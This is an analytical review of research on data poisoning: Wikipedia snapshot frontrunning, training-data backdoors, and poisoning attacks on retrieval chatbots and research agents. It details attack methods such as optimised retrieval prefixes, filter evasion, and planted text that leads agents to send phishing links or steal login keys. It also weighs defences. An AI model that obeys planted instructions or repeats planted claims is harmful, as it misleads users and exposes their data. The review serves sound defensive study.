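In 2022, English Wikipedia started a new snapshot on the 1st and the 20th of each month. Each snapshot took nearly a day to make and covered the articles in a regular order, so Carlini and colleagues could usually predict to within about half an hour when a given article would be copied. A false sentence on the page at that moment stays in the snapshot permanently, even if an editor deletes it from the live article a minute later. Carlini and colleagues call this attack *frontrunning* because the attacker edits the article just before it is copied.

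A well-timed edit can still miss the snapshot in two ways. The attacker may make it after the article's turn has passed, or so early that an editor reverts it before the turn comes. Editing earlier lowers the risk of being late but gives editors more time. For each article, the chance of success is:

Pr[in snapshot] = Pr[edit comes before the copy] × Pr[no reversion before the copy]

The researchers estimated that, averaged over all articles and with the most favourable timing, 6.5% of such edits to English Wikipedia would end up in the snapshot. This is low compared with the 32% of reverted edits that lasted more than an hour, because the public records showed only a period within which each article was copied. The researchers counted an edit as too late if it came after the start of that period, and otherwise required it to survive until the end. They also allowed only one attempt per article,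 whereas a real attacker could try again.

Other simplifications make the estimate too high. The researchers picked the best timing with hindsight and ignored account blocks and limits on how fast a user can edit. They expected these restrictions to keep anyone from actually corrupting 6.5% of the encyclopedia. The figure makes more sense as an attacker's rough chance of corrupting one chosen article.

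The researchers repeated the analysis for 35 other language editions. The estimates ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%, and 22 of the editions were easier to poison than the English one. They attribute this mostly to smaller encyclopedias being copied faster and at a steadier pace, which makes the time of copying easier to predict. A low estimate doesn't prove that an edition is safe. In editions with few edits, such as Slovak and Slovenian, the records show the time of copying less precisely, so the cautious method produces a very low estimate.

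### Whether a few captured edits matter in training

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether a small number of bad pages can affect a model that learns from billions of words. They trained 72 models with 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents in their data. The models had between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The poisoned documents were meant to create a *backdoor*, a hidden behaviour that appears only after a trigger phrase. In this study, the behaviour was writing gibberish.

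With 250 poisoned documents, the backdoor worked at every model size tested, even though they made up only 0.00016% of the largest model's training text. A hundred documents were not enough. Larger models train on more clean text, but this didn't weaken the attack, so the number of poisoned documents mattered more than their share.

That is still far from a practical attack through Wikipedia. At a success rate of 6.5%, someone would have to edit about 3,800 articles to get 250 poisoned ones into a single snapshot, and editors would surely notice. The poisoned documents also consisted largely of random word fragments, which a bot or a patroller would remove from an encyclopedia at once. In another experiment, further training on clean data weakened a similar backdoor. Teaching a model to write gibberish after a trigger is also a different task from teaching it a false fact that contradicts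 the rest of its training data. Souly and colleagues' result removes one reason to think small amounts of poison are harmless, but it doesn't establish how many edits a planted claim would need.

### Defences for copied pages

Carlini and colleagues proposed that Wikipedia copy its articles for a snapshot in random order over a longer period, so that an attacker would have to keep the false text on the page for most of that time. They calculated that this would protect 89.5% of articles if the snapshot were spread over 24 hours and detection took 2.5 hours on average. The 2.5 hours looks slightly too low. If a tenth of reversions take more than a day, these alone bring the average to at least 2.4 hours, and those that take between an hour and a day raise it above 2.5. The protection is weaker if the attacker uses several accounts to restore the text after each reversion.

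The other proposal is to hold each snapshot for a while before release and apply any corrections that trusted editors make in the meantime. Lengthening the wait from 5 minutes to a day would raise the share of bad edits removed from 50% to 90%. An agent that reads Wikipedia live could similarly prefer the latest version of an article that went unchanged for a day. It would miss the past day's news, which matters for topics like elections but very little for stable facts like the boiling point of ethanol.

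Both changes work only if someone recognizes the bad edit, and the researchers point out that attackers could choose quiet articles or editions with few moderators. The researchers reported the weakness to researchers at Wikimedia, who acknowledged it before the paper came out. The 6.5% figure is for the 2022 snapshot procedure, and a later procedure would need a new measurement.

Some image datasets contain only web addresses and captions, and each developer downloads the pictures separately. If a domain has since expired, anyone can buy it and serve different pictures. For $60, an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of the images in either of two large datasets, although the researchers found no sign that anyone had. For these datasets, they instead recommended publishing a hash of each image so that developers can detect replaced pictures, and six datasets have since done so.

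A hash check also rejects harmless changes. When the researchers tried in 2023 to re-download a 2018 collection of 3.3 million images, 2.9 million were still online, but only 1.1 million matched the originals. Resizing or re-encoding an image is enough to break the match, and live articles change far more than that.

### Edits that nobody catches

Edit histories give reversion times only for edits that somebody reverted. Suppose editors revert 900 bad edits, with a median time of 5 minutes. The history shows the same 900 times and the same median whether they missed 100 other bad edits or 10,000. A claim that editors revert 90% of bad edits within a day therefore applies only to the bad edits they eventually revert.

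The vandalism that people and bots catch within minutes is often obvious, such as insults or deleted paragraphs. A planted false claim is much harder for them to notice when it is written in the right tone and has a reference attached.

The Zhemao hoaxes on Chinese Wikipedia are an extreme case. Between 2012 and 2022, a contributor with that username wrote more than 200 connected articles about invented medieval Russian history, including a silver mine in the real town of Kashin. She claimed to have a doctorate in history from Moscow State University and used at least four other accounts to fake support for her work. She was actually a housewife who could not read Russian or English fluently and made things up to fill the gaps in machine translations. Other editors made her article on Soviet deportations of Chinese people a "featured article", a mark of high quality, and it was translated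 into English, Arabic and Russian.

Her articles survived largely because they had references. Editors checked that sources existed and looked for plagiarism, but they rarely checked whether an obscure Russian book said what the article claimed. In 2022 a Chinese novelist known as Yifan, who was researching a book, noticed that the corresponding articles on Russian Wikipedia were much shorter or missing. One reference on medieval mining led to an article about modern automated mining. He asked Russian speakers to check others, and they found that some of the cited pages and editions did not exist. He published his findings that June, and volunteers deleted most of her articles within the month.

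A false article that takes almost no effort can last as long as Zhemao's hoax, which took years of work. In May 2005, an unregistered user spent eleven minutes on English Wikipedia and created a two-sentence article about an invented Aboriginal god called Jar'Edo Wens, probably a respelling of Jared Owens. The article cited no sources. Nobody spotted the hoax until November 2014, and the article stayed up until March 2015.

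These cases became famous because they lasted so long, so we can't use them to estimate how common such hoaxes are. They do show that some bad edits survive far longer than a day, but we can't learn from an edit history what share of them do. One way to find out would be to check a random sample of old sentences against their sources, but this is slow and misses falsehoods that the sources themselves contain.

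If agents read a long-lived hoax once a week for ten years, they read it about 520 times. They would read the busy page in the earlier example that many times in just over five hours. But an obscure article may be the only thing an agent finds on its subject. Few other pages are likely to contradict a false article about the Kashin silver mine, whereas a search on a popular topic returns plenty of competing text.

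### What reviewers notice in a passage

Researchers can study which edits reviewers miss without editing Wikipedia, by showing people poisoned passages in a separate study. *SilentRetrieval* (Qian, 2026) did this as a small addition to a laboratory attack on chatbots that answer from a document collection. Such attacks often change a passage word by word until the retrieval system ranks it highly, which can turn the passage into nonsense. Qian's method penalizes unnatural wording during this process, then has a language model add the false claim in the style of the passage.

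In the main test, which used 361,000 Wikipedia passages, the poisoned passage appeared in the top ten results for 84.6% of questions, and the model endorsed the false answer for 57.5%. With a collection of 21 million passages, these rates fell to 74.2% and 41.5%. Qian added whole new passages to private copies, so the results don't show what happens after an edit to a live article. Qian also used only old, fairly weak models to answer the questions, chiefly Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters.

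For the reviewer study, Qian formatted 150 passages as Wikipedia paragraphs. Fifty came from the new method, 50 from an earlier attack called PoisonedRAG, and 50 from an older attack not designed to keep the text readable. Three volunteers with experience of editing Wikipedia judged whether each passage would likely survive "new page patrol", editors' check of newly created articles. They passed 78% of the new method's passages, 34% of PoisonedRAG's and 12% of the older attack's.

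Qian treats the result only as evidence of how plausible the passages look. The three volunteers may not judge as active patrollers do, and they didn't see the account's history or the surrounding article. The study also didn't test whether other editors might return to a passage later. It included no genuine paragraphs either, which makes the 78% pass rate hard to interpret. If the volunteers would have passed 80% of real Wikipedia text, the poisoned passages were practically indistinguishable from it, but if they would have passed 99%, they noticed something wrong in a good many.

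A larger study in the same paper did include ordinary text. Ten people with experience in language-processing research rated 600 documents, 150 of each kind, and Qian counted a document as flagged if its combined suspiciousness score was at least 4 out of 5. The raters flagged 7.3% of the ordinary documents, 14.7% of those from the new method, 56.7% of PoisonedRAG's and 83.3% of the unreadable attack's. They flagged 22 of the new method's documents and 11 ordinary ones, a twofold difference that could be due to chance (p ≈ 0.064). With so few flagged in either group, the study also can't establish that readers see no difference between them.

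Both groups judged how a passage reads, and neither was asked to look up the claim. This reasonably imitates a hurried first check, but Zhemao was exposed by looking up the claims. Judging how a passage reads also seems a weak defence against somebody who edits a page that already ranks well, since that person can write a normal sentence from the start.

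## Laboratory experiments with poisoned document collections

Researchers can test poisoning attacks without touching a public site. They add poisoned passages to a private copy of a document collection, ask a chatbot questions, and check whether the system retrieves a poisoned passage and whether the model then uses it. In some of these experiments, attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time.

### The standard design

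Most of the experiments use the same few collections. Natural Questions has about 2.7 million passages from Wikipedia, HotpotQA has 5.2 million, and MS MARCO has 8.8 million passages from web pages. The researchers typically pick 100 of the questions that come with a collection, all with short factual answers. They choose a wrong answer for each question and insert one or more passages that support it. The *attack success rate* is the share of these questions for which the chatbot gives the attacker's answer.

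The retriever in these experiments doesn't look for matching words. An *embedding model* turns each passage into a vector, a list of several hundred or several thousand numbers, so that texts on similar subjects get similar vectors. It does the same with the question, and the retriever returns the passages with the closest vectors, usually five. The most common measure of closeness is cosine similarity:

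sim(q, p) = (q · p) / (‖q‖ × ‖p‖)

The dot product q · p multiplies the two vectors number by number and adds up the results. Dividing it by both vectors' lengths gives a similarity score that depends only on the angle between them. For example, a question at (3, 4) and a passage at (4, 3) have a dot product of 24, and both vectors have length 5, so their similarity is 24/25, or 0.96. A passage at (8, 6) also scores 0.96, although its dot product with the question is 48. Some systems rank by the dot product alone, so an attacker can also raise a passage's rank by making its vector longer.

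The model then receives the question, the five passages and the developer's instruction to answer from them. A model that follows this instruction will repeat a false claim if the passages contain nothing else on the subject. The success rate therefore partly measures how well the model follows its developer's instruction.

### Matching the question and changing the answer

*PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) requires that the retriever return a poisoned passage for the target question and that the model give the attacker's answer after reading it.

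These conditions can conflict because the retriever encodes the whole passage as a single vector. The text closest to a question is the question itself, but a copy of the question contains no answer. When Zou and colleagues inserted such copies into Natural Questions, the retriever returned them every time, yet the chatbot gave the wrong answer to only 3% of the questions. They also tried text optimized only to steer the model. The retriever never returned it, and the attack's success rate was 2%.

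The researchers solved this by building each passage from two parts. GPT-4 wrote about 30 words supporting the wrong answer, such as a short news item about Tim Cook becoming the head of OpenAI. The researchers put text in front of this that was meant only to resemble the question. An attacker with no access to the retriever could repeat the question there.

With five such passages per question, the attack succeeded for 97% of the questions on Natural Questions, using Google's PaLM 2 as the model. Across eight models and three collections, the success rate ranged from 88% to 99%. The attack still succeeded for 94% to 100% of questions with a much larger collection of 21 million passages from a 2018 copy of English Wikipedia. The poisoned passages came up for only 0.3% of 1,000 unrelated questions and changed none of the answers, so the chatbot's owner would be unlikely to notice them in ordinary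 use.

These rates depend heavily on the share of retrieved passages that are poisoned. The retriever returned five passages per question, and on Natural Questions 96% of them were the attacker's, so the model usually had almost nothing else to read. When Zou and colleagues retrieved 50 passages instead, about a tenth of them poisoned, the success rate on HotpotQA fell from 99% to 41%.

Without the repeated question, the false text still succeeded for 69% of the questions in Natural Questions and all of those in HotpotQA. A planted claim is about the same subject as the question, so its vector is often similar to the question's.

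### Why injected instructions need help

An instruction to send out a user's files has nothing to do with a question about travel expenses, so their embedding vectors are far apart. This explains why Chang and colleagues found that ordinary injected text was never retrieved for natural questions. To enter the top five results, a text must be more similar to the question than the fifth-best genuine passage is. On MS MARCO, that passage had an average similarity of 0.75 to the question when their attack worked, and up to 0.82 when it failed. Some injected instructions had a similarity of about −0.1 on their own.

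Chang and colleagues use an automated search to find the short prefix they put in front of the instruction. The search tries many word combinations and keeps those that bring the whole text closer to the question. It needs only the vectors that a commercial embedding service sells to any customer, and costs as little as $0.21 per question. An attacker can reuse a prefix made for one instruction, because it also raises the similarity of other instructions to the question.

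On seven of the 11 collections, a prefix of 5 to 10 tokens put the poisoned text in the top five almost every time. On MS MARCO and ArguAna (a collection of arguments), it took about 15 tokens to reach success rates that were typically above 80%. The results depended on how many genuine passages closely matched the question, and the size of the collection made no visible difference.

Chang and colleagues compared eight embedding models on a single collection of financial questions. The poisoned text reached the top five for 90% of questions with OpenAI's model and for 100% with each of the other seven. Both figures are multiples of ten, which suggests that the comparison used few questions.

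An attacker also has to know, or guess, which embedding model the target uses. Prefixes made for the other seven models worked on OpenAI's in only 0 to 30% of cases. Prefixes made for OpenAI's model worked better on the other models, with an average success rate of 74% across all eight.

For the agent experiments, Chang and colleagues used the mailbox of an Enron employee. Enron was an American energy company whose internal emails became public. The LLM Claude Sonnet 4 generated ten ordinary questions from the emails in the mailbox. The researchers planted one poisoned email for each question and repeated every test five times. The ranges in the table cover two versions of the prefix, one of which also included the user's question.

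| What the attacker wanted | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed answer to the user's question | 2–16% | 0–4% |
| A phishing link in an outgoing email | 66–84% | 64–74% |
| An outgoing email that passes the instruction on | 0–18% | 46–64% |
| A phishing link sent to every contact | 92–98% | 58–84% |
| Theft of login keys, one agent | 2–4% | 22–26% |
| Theft of login keys, several cooperating agents | 72–80% | 36–42% |

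The retriever returned the poisoned email in at least 98% of cases, so the differences in the table come almost entirely from what happened after retrieval. The paper's headline figure of 80% for stealing login keys applies only to a group of agents running on GPT-4o. A single GPT-4o agent almost never ran the malicious program. Chang and colleagues suspect that in the group, the agent that runs programs trusts code from another agent and never sees the email the code came from.

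The optimized prefix made less difference here than in the large collections. Repeating the user's question in front of the instruction also got the email retrieved every time, except in the test with outgoing emails, where it worked in 56 to 63% of cases. In the group of agents, this simple method led to theft in 56% of runs with either model. The optimized prefix led to theft more often than that with GPT-4o, but less often with GPT-4o-mini.

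### One poisoned passage among correct ones

Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, reran 13 published attacks under the same conditions, with GPT-4o-mini as the default model. PoisonedRAG succeeded on 62% of questions from Natural Questions, compared with 97% in the original study. The researchers think the likely reason is the change of model from PaLM 2, which was no longer available.

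In the original collection, the top five results for most questions included only one correct passage, which left room for poisoned ones. The researchers then added more passages containing the correct answers, and PoisonedRAG's success rate fell to 11% after a medium-sized expansion and to 3% after a large one. The usual test collections therefore favour the attacker, and success rates measured on them are a better guide to attacks on obscure subjects than on widely covered ones.

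The CorruptRAG attack held up best in the expanded collections. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) introduced it and limits the attacker to one text per question. The text presents the accepted answer as outdated and the attacker's answer as current. In the benchmark, the version reworded by an LLM succeeded for 88% of questions on the original Natural Questions, 50% after the medium expansion and 20% after the large one. On the large version of MS MARCO, it succeeded for 44%.

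Lu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ToxicRAG*, developed the same idea into a longer story. The passage gives the accepted answer, describes invented events that supposedly overturned it, and cites several authorities as now accepting the new one. Their example question is who played Mr. Willoughby in the 1995 film *Sense and Sensibility*. The passage says that earlier cast lists named Greg Wise, then claims that newly catalogued studio contracts have corrected the record and that film archives now credit Hugh Grant.

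With one such passage per question, the attack succeeded for 86 to 91% of questions on Natural Questions, 74 to 80% on HotpotQA and 61 to 63% on MS MARCO, depending on the model. PoisonedRAG, also limited to one passage, succeeded for 30 to 46% of questions on Natural Questions.

But the tests used only small extracts from the collections. The Natural Questions test had 115 to 127 genuine passages and 100 poisoned ones, so nearly half of what the retriever could find was false. The MS MARCO test had a smaller share of poisoned passages, with 9,139 genuine ones, and a poisoned passage reached the top five for only 66% of questions. Dividing the attack's success rates by this figure gives 92 to 95%, so the model nearly always adopted the false claim once a poisoned passage was retrieved. Most failures occurred because no poisoned passage reached the top five.

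The results also vary too much to rank the attacks. Lu and colleagues report 88% for Llama 3 on Natural Questions in their main comparison but 71% in another test with apparently identical settings. This gap of 17 percentage points is larger than ToxicRAG's lead of 5 to 9 points over the best earlier attack on that collection. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that this kind of story works better than earlier attacks, although it is good evidence that a single passage can be enough.

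### Which defences held

The benchmark also tested seven defences. The table gives the success rates of three attacks on Natural Questions with GPT-4o-mini.

| Defence | PoisonedRAG | Injected instruction | CorruptRAG, reworded |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62% | 94% | 88% |
| Rewording the question | 62% | 93% | 83% |
| Perplexity filter | 60% | 94% | 89% |
| Norm filter | 61% | 94% | 89% |
| InstructRAG | 57% | 41% | 62% |
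| AstuteRAG | 58% | 42% | 69% |
| RobustRAG | 31% | 28% | 26% |
| TrustRAG | 5% | 3% | 4% |

Rewording the question before the search, a defense meant to break the match with the poisoned passage, fails because the reworded question still has a similar vector. Chang and colleagues found that rewording lowered their attack's success rate by less than ten percentage points on most collections, and did not lower it at all when the attacker had prepared for several wordings.

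Perplexity measures how unexpected a text is to a language model. A filter based on it can catch gibberish, but it misses fluent false text. Such a filter initially singled out the prefixes that Chang and colleagues had made. The researchers evaded it by repeating the poisoned text, which lowered its perplexity below that of genuine documents.

InstructRAG and AstuteRAG, which change how the model handles retrieved passages, helped more against injected instructions than against false claims. RobustRAG limits the influence of any one passage by processing the passages separately and then combining the results. It cut the success rate of all three attacks to about 30%, but only 39 to 46% of the answers were correct.

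TrustRAG, which combines a filter with changes to the rest of the system, was the only defence that nearly stopped the attacks. With it, all seven attacks that aimed at a specific wrong answer had success rates between 3% and 6%, and 68% to 72% of answers were correct. TrustRAG probably lowers accuracy even when there is no attack. One attack in the benchmark, Phantom, had no effect on Natural Questions, but accuracy in that test was 99% without a defence and 82% with TrustRAG.

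Zhang, Xin and colleagues conclude that no current defence gives robust protection. This sounds too pessimistic given TrustRAG's results on Natural Questions, but they reran existing attacks without letting an attacker adapt to each defence. Attacks adapted in this way defeated rewording and perplexity filters in the experiments by Chang and colleagues. Lu and colleagues tested no defences, so their study can't show whether TrustRAG would stop a ToxicRAG passage.

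In the benchmark, ranking passages by cosine similarity was safer than ranking them by dot product, especially against attackers who knew the retriever's parameters. Adding correct passages also protected the chatbot, without anyone having to detect the false ones.

### Whether newer models resist better

The benchmark compared ten models that were current in early 2025, from families including GPT, Gemini, Llama and Claude. All were substantially vulnerable, but Claude was much more resistant than the rest, particularly when the attacker wanted a specific wrong answer, so a model can learn some resistance. Size alone doesn't seem to provide it, since the larger open models that Chang and colleagues tested were no safer than the smaller ones, and sometimes less safe.

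*ToxicRAG* is from September 2026, but Lu and colleagues used only small models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, from the Llama 3 and Qwen families. Chang and colleagues' agents ran on GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, which date from 2024. We can't tell from these results how the leading models of autumn 2026 would do.

Models may improve on questions like the one about Mr. Willoughby, because a model that learned the cast of a famous film in training can detect a passage that contradicts it. But developers add retrieval so that new information can override what the model learned in training, and a ToxicRAG passage imitates such an update. For a restaurant that opened last month, the model has learned nothing that could contradict the passage.

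### From a fixed collection to a public page

The setup in these experiments closely resembles a company chatbot that answers from a stored copy of Wikipedia, so the results on retrieval and on the model's response probably apply fairly well to such a chatbot. The results are less informative about how the poisoned passage gets into the collection.

All of these studies assume that the attacker can add text. Zou and colleagues defend this assumption by citing Carlini and colleagues' estimate that 6.5% of malicious edits could end up in a Wikipedia snapshot, and argue that editing a few articles would be enough. At that rate, an attacker would need about 15 edits on average to get one passage into a snapshot and about 77 to get five into the same snapshot, and each failed edit would give editors another chance to notice the attack.

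An attacker who edits an article also doesn't choose how it is split into passages. For their largest test, Zou and colleagues split Wikipedia's articles into 100-word pieces but inserted their poisoned passages separately. In a real edit, a PoisonedRAG text of about 40 words would share its piece with some 60 words of the genuine article, so the piece's vector would differ from that of the poisoned text alone. A ToxicRAG passage of 220 words would be split across at least three pieces, which might separate the false answer from the story that makes it believable.

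The attacker usually has to know the question too. An approximate wording is often enough, since rewording the question is a weak defence. But an attacker who doesn't know the subject needs far more text. *POISONCRAFT* (Shao, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack for this case. The chatbot still answers correctly but also recommends the attacker's website. The attack requires full access to the retriever and control of 0.5% of the collection, which would be about 105,000 of the 21 million passages in the Wikipedia copy.

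The chatbots in these experiments normally search once, using the user's own words, whereas an agent writes its own queries and may search several times. When Zou and colleagues tried their attack on an agent that alternates between reasoning and searching, the attack's success rate fell from 97% to 72% on Natural Questions, from 99% to 58% on HotpotQA and from 91% to 52% on MS MARCO. Attacks weakened similarly in the benchmark's longer conversations, where the system rewrites each question based on what came before. FLARE, which retrieves text only when needed, was highly resistant because it often skipped the search. The benchmark's LLM agents remained highly vulnerable, but they looked up solved tasks in a stored memory rather than searching the web.

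Search engines also use more than vector similarity. Chang and colleagues didn't test their prefixes on systems that combine vectors with keyword search or use a second model to reorder the results. Researchers therefore need to run separate experiments on agents that search the live web.

Finally, nobody edits these collections. This matters little for email, because no moderator reads a mailbox before the agent does. On Wikipedia, however, a paragraph that opens with a restated question or an odd string of words would look out of place. Qian's SilentRetrieval addresses this problem directly by trying to keep its passages readable. A ToxicRAG passage also reads smoothly, but it states that several named institutions have revised a well-known fact, and an editor who asks for a source will find none.

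## Emulated edits to pages that research agents find

Zhang and colleagues measured how often a poisoned page turns up in research agents' live web searches, which a test on a fixed document collection can't show. Their attack, Web Agent Retrieval Poisoning (WARP), adds a short promotional text to a page that agents already retrieve often. The researchers emulated the edit by changing only the copy of the page that the agent received.

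### How the emulation works

The three open-source agents ran real searches through Serper, a service that supplies Google results. The researchers placed a program called GEOSTORM between the agents and Serper. If the target page appeared in the results, GEOSTORM appended the planted text to what Serper returned for that page. Otherwise, the agent received unaltered results and the attack failed in that run, as a real one would.

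For each agent and topic, the researchers targeted the user-generated page that came up most often in clean runs. GPT-4o-mini wrote a passage of 80 to 120 words promoting an invented product or business, reworked it to address the topic's questions, and then cut it to about 13 words. The researchers held back a fifth of the questions during the reworking, presumably to see whether the text would also work on questions it didn't address. But GPT-4o-mini had seen every question when it wrote the first version, so this wasn't a fair test.

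The emulation assumes that the planted text has survived moderation and that the search engine has indexed it. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they measured neither. They call their results a conservative lower bound with respect to placement, because the planted text always came last. This is fair for full threads, where an agent may cut off the end, but not for snippets, where a real search engine might have left out the planted sentence.

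### One page, three pages or a whole forum section

The share of all reports that name the planted product is the exposure rate multiplied by the conditional mention rate. For Co-STORM with one altered page:

Pr[mention] = Pr[exposure] × Pr[mention | exposure] = 60.6% × 50.6% = 30.7%

The researchers also tried altering the three most frequently retrieved pages for each topic, and then every page in one section of a site, such as all the threads in a subreddit about Comcast.

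| Agent | Pages altered | Exposure rate | Conditional mention rate | Share of all reports naming the product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Co-STORM | One | 60.6% | 50.6% | 30.7% |
| Co-STORM | Three | 66.1% | 61.9% | 40.9% |
| Co-STORM | Whole section | 66.7% | 61.0% | 40.7% |
| STORM | One | 76.2% | 48.6% | 37.1% |
| STORM | Three | 87.5% | 52.4% | 45.8% |
| STORM | Whole section | 90.3% | 56.9% | 51.4% |
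| OmniThink | One | 57.4% | 37.8% | 21.7% |
| OmniThink | Three | 78.7% | 41.7% | 32.8% |
| OmniThink | Whole section | 86.4% | 23.1% | 20.0% |

Altering three pages instead of one helped the attacker with every agent. Altering a whole section helped further only with STORM. With OmniThink, it produced the highest exposure rate but the fewest mentions. This may be because many threads in a section are only loosely related to the question, so OmniThink tends to discard them when it selects text for the report, but Zhang and colleagues don't test this.

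The researchers describe exposure as the bottleneck of the attack, which holds for Co-STORM but not for STORM. With one altered page, the attack failed in 39% of Co-STORM's runs because the agent never received the poisoned page, and in 30% because it received the page but didn't name the product. For STORM, the figures were 24% and 39%. OmniThink missed the page more often than it left out the name when the researchers altered one page, but not when they altered three pages or a whole section.

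The overall rates also seem to leave out some questions. STORM's exposure rate of 76.2% matches 109 out of 143 questions, but no whole number out of the study's 176. Removing the 33 questions about supplements, for which STORM never received a poisoned page, leaves 143. If the researchers calculated the rates this way, STORM named the planted product in about 30% of reports across all 176 questions, not 37%.

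### What the figure of 38 to 51% measures

In their results section, Zhang and colleagues report that when one page was poisoned, agents named the product in 37.8%, 48.6% and 50.6% of reports from runs in which they received that page. In the abstract, the researchers describe these figures as the share of reports that cite the planted content (38 to 51%). Across all reports in the test, agents named the product in 22 to 37% and cited the poisoned page in 34 to 61%.

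The abstract has a similar error where it lists citation rates of 30 to 53% for a "more aggressive attack" on an entire subreddit. These are also conditional mention rates, from a test in which the researchers altered three full threads per topic.

The trade press mostly avoided the mistake. Search Engine Land's *A 13-word edit can steer what deep-research AI agents recommend* and Help Net Security's *Using Reddit to manipulate AI search results is surprisingly easy* both explain that the percentages apply only once an agent has retrieved the page. *Security of Deep Research Agents*, an academic survey by Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026), repeats the abstract's claim without this condition.

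A citation is weak evidence that an attack worked, because the attacker picks pages that agents already use and many reports would cite them anyway. For example, Co-STORM's clean report on Mexican food in Austin cited a thread from the same subreddit for a real restaurant. Normal use of these pages would not explain a mention of an invented restaurant.

### Why the agents differ

Co-STORM writes its report from a knowledge base of notes. It adds every snippet it retrieves to these notes without filtering, so the planted sentence always reached them. STORM researches a question from three perspectives, with three rounds of simulated conversation for each. A snippet that one simulated expert ignores may still influence another, which makes the outcome less predictable.

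OmniThink keeps only the three pieces of text closest in meaning to the section it is writing, so a planted sentence has no effect unless the piece containing it is among them. Zhang and colleagues attribute OmniThink's better resistance to this step. The explanation is plausible, but they didn't run OmniThink without the step or add the step to another agent, so some other difference in design could be responsible.

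Co-STORM named the product more often than OmniThink, although by the researchers' count planted text made up 0.1% of what Co-STORM retrieved and 3.1% of what OmniThink retrieved. The share of planted text therefore doesn't explain the ranking.

### Longer text and full threads

The researchers tested the effect of length by shortening one promotional passage to several sizes and running the attack on questions about cancelling Comcast. The table gives conditional mention rates.

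| Planted text | Co-STORM | STORM | OmniThink |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 words | 15% | 43% | 25% |
| 13 words | 72% | 67% | 50% |
| 18 words | 79% | 80% | 38% |
| 21 words | 100% | 89% | 50% |
| 131 words | 100% | 76% | 50% |

Eight words were usually enough to get the page cited but not to get the product named. Zhang and colleagues think that so short a text gives the model too little material for a recommendation. About 20 words, roughly the length of an ordinary snippet, were enough for Co-STORM and STORM to name the product. OmniThink's rates show no clear pattern, as one would expect if its selection step decides the outcome.

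The samples are small. At 13 words, Co-STORM named the product in 13 of 18 exposed runs, compared with 7 of 17 in the main experiment, which used the same topic and about the same length. GPT-4o-mini may have worded the short versions differently each time. Gaps of 10 or 20 percentage points in this table therefore mean little, although Co-STORM's rise from 15% to 100% is too large to dismiss.

To see what happens when agents read more than snippets, the researchers fetched full threads from a Reddit archive and appended about 130 words of promotion to each of three threads per topic.

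| Agent | Exposure rate | Conditional mention rate | Share of all reports naming the product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Co-STORM | 35.7% | 52.5% | 18.8% |
| STORM | 75.6% | 40.6% | 30.7% |
| OmniThink | 61.7% | 29.7% | 18.3% |

Zhang and colleagues compare these results with the attack on a single snippet and conclude that full threads dilute the planted text but don't neutralize it. The attack on three snippets is a better comparison because it also altered three pages. Compared with that attack, the conditional mention rates fell by 9 to 12 percentage points, even though the planted text was ten times as long. The share of all reports naming the product fell by a third for STORM and by more than half for Co-STORM. Much of Co-STORM's decline came from a drop in its exposure rate from 66% to 36%, which the researchers don't explain.

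An agent that reads whole pages is harder to poison than one that relies on snippets, but a paragraph planted at the bottom of a long thread can still end up in the agent's report.

### Topics that resisted

The attack's success also depended on the topic. With one altered page, Co-STORM named the invented business in 89% of exposed runs about brunch in Detroit, 67% of those about alternatives to the roadside service AAA, and 14% of those comparing a Roomba with a Dyson vacuum cleaner. For cryptocurrency, the rate was 30% for Co-STORM, 22% for OmniThink and 0% for STORM. Most topics had only 11 questions, so one or two runs can shift these percentages considerably.

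Zhang and colleagues suggest that models are more sceptical of an unknown cryptocurrency than of an unknown roadside service. A larger experiment by Luo and Chen (2026), *One Polluted Page Is Enough*, offers some support for this. They collected real search results for 225 products and replaced the name of a real brand with an invented one in the top three pages. Averaged over 12 models, the invented brand appeared in 82% of answers about dining but only 23% of those about phones and computers.

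Luo and Chen also asked six of the models for recommendations without giving them any pages. In categories where the models named much the same brands, they were harder to fool (a correlation of −0.65 across 15 categories). This would explain why an invented coin fails, since the model already knows Bitcoin and Ethereum, while it has no default recommendation for brunch in Detroit. The vacuum cleaner questions may have been harder to attack simply because they ask which of two named products is better, so a third product doesn't answer them.

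The agents almost never received a poisoned page for the two supplement topics, weight loss and muscle building, because few user-generated pages recurred for those topics.

### Questions about little-known supplements

After moderators of supplement forums reported attempts at similar manipulation, the researchers ran a second experiment with more specific questions about supplements. They searched subreddits for posts from the past two years in which people were deciding whether to take something, and kept those about compounds with little good evidence behind them, such as experimental peptides. GPT-4o-mini turned the posts into questions for a research agent. The researchers removed near-duplicates and gave the remaining 460 questions to Co-STORM. The planted text promoted a compound that doesn't exist.

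Co-STORM received the text for 99 of the 460 questions (21.5%) and named the compound in 46 reports (10%). The conditional mention rate, the share of reports naming the compound when Co-STORM received the text, was 46.5%, close to the 50.6% in the main experiment. Fewer reports named the compound mainly because the poisoned text came up less often. The 460 questions cover many compounds and personal situations, whereas the main experiment largely rewords a few questions. Real users' questions are probably also varied, so 21.5% is a more realistic exposure rate than the main experiment's 60.6%. It may still be somewhat high, since the questions come from Reddit posts and a search for one could easily lead back to Reddit.

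Zhang and colleagues say in their introduction that reports recommended a fake compound 10% of the time, but they counted all reports that mentioned it. In their published example, Co-STORM writes that some people who were unhappy with the original compound had switched to the invented one and got better results. This is closer to hearsay than to a recommendation, though it may be enough to persuade a reader who is already considering an experimental peptide.

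### Blocking user-generated sites

A developer can stop this attack on Reddit by blocking the agent from reading the site. The researchers tested this defense on Co-STORM by blocking all eight sites they classed as user-generated and rerunning the 176 questions without any attack. The agent didn't search for replacements. It used 10.2 pages per question instead of 12.5 and wrote slightly shorter reports.

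A language model trained as a grader scored the reports from 1 to 5 for coverage, novelty, relevance and depth. The average score fell from 4.30 to 4.26, and a measure of source diversity fell from 0.604 to 0.585.

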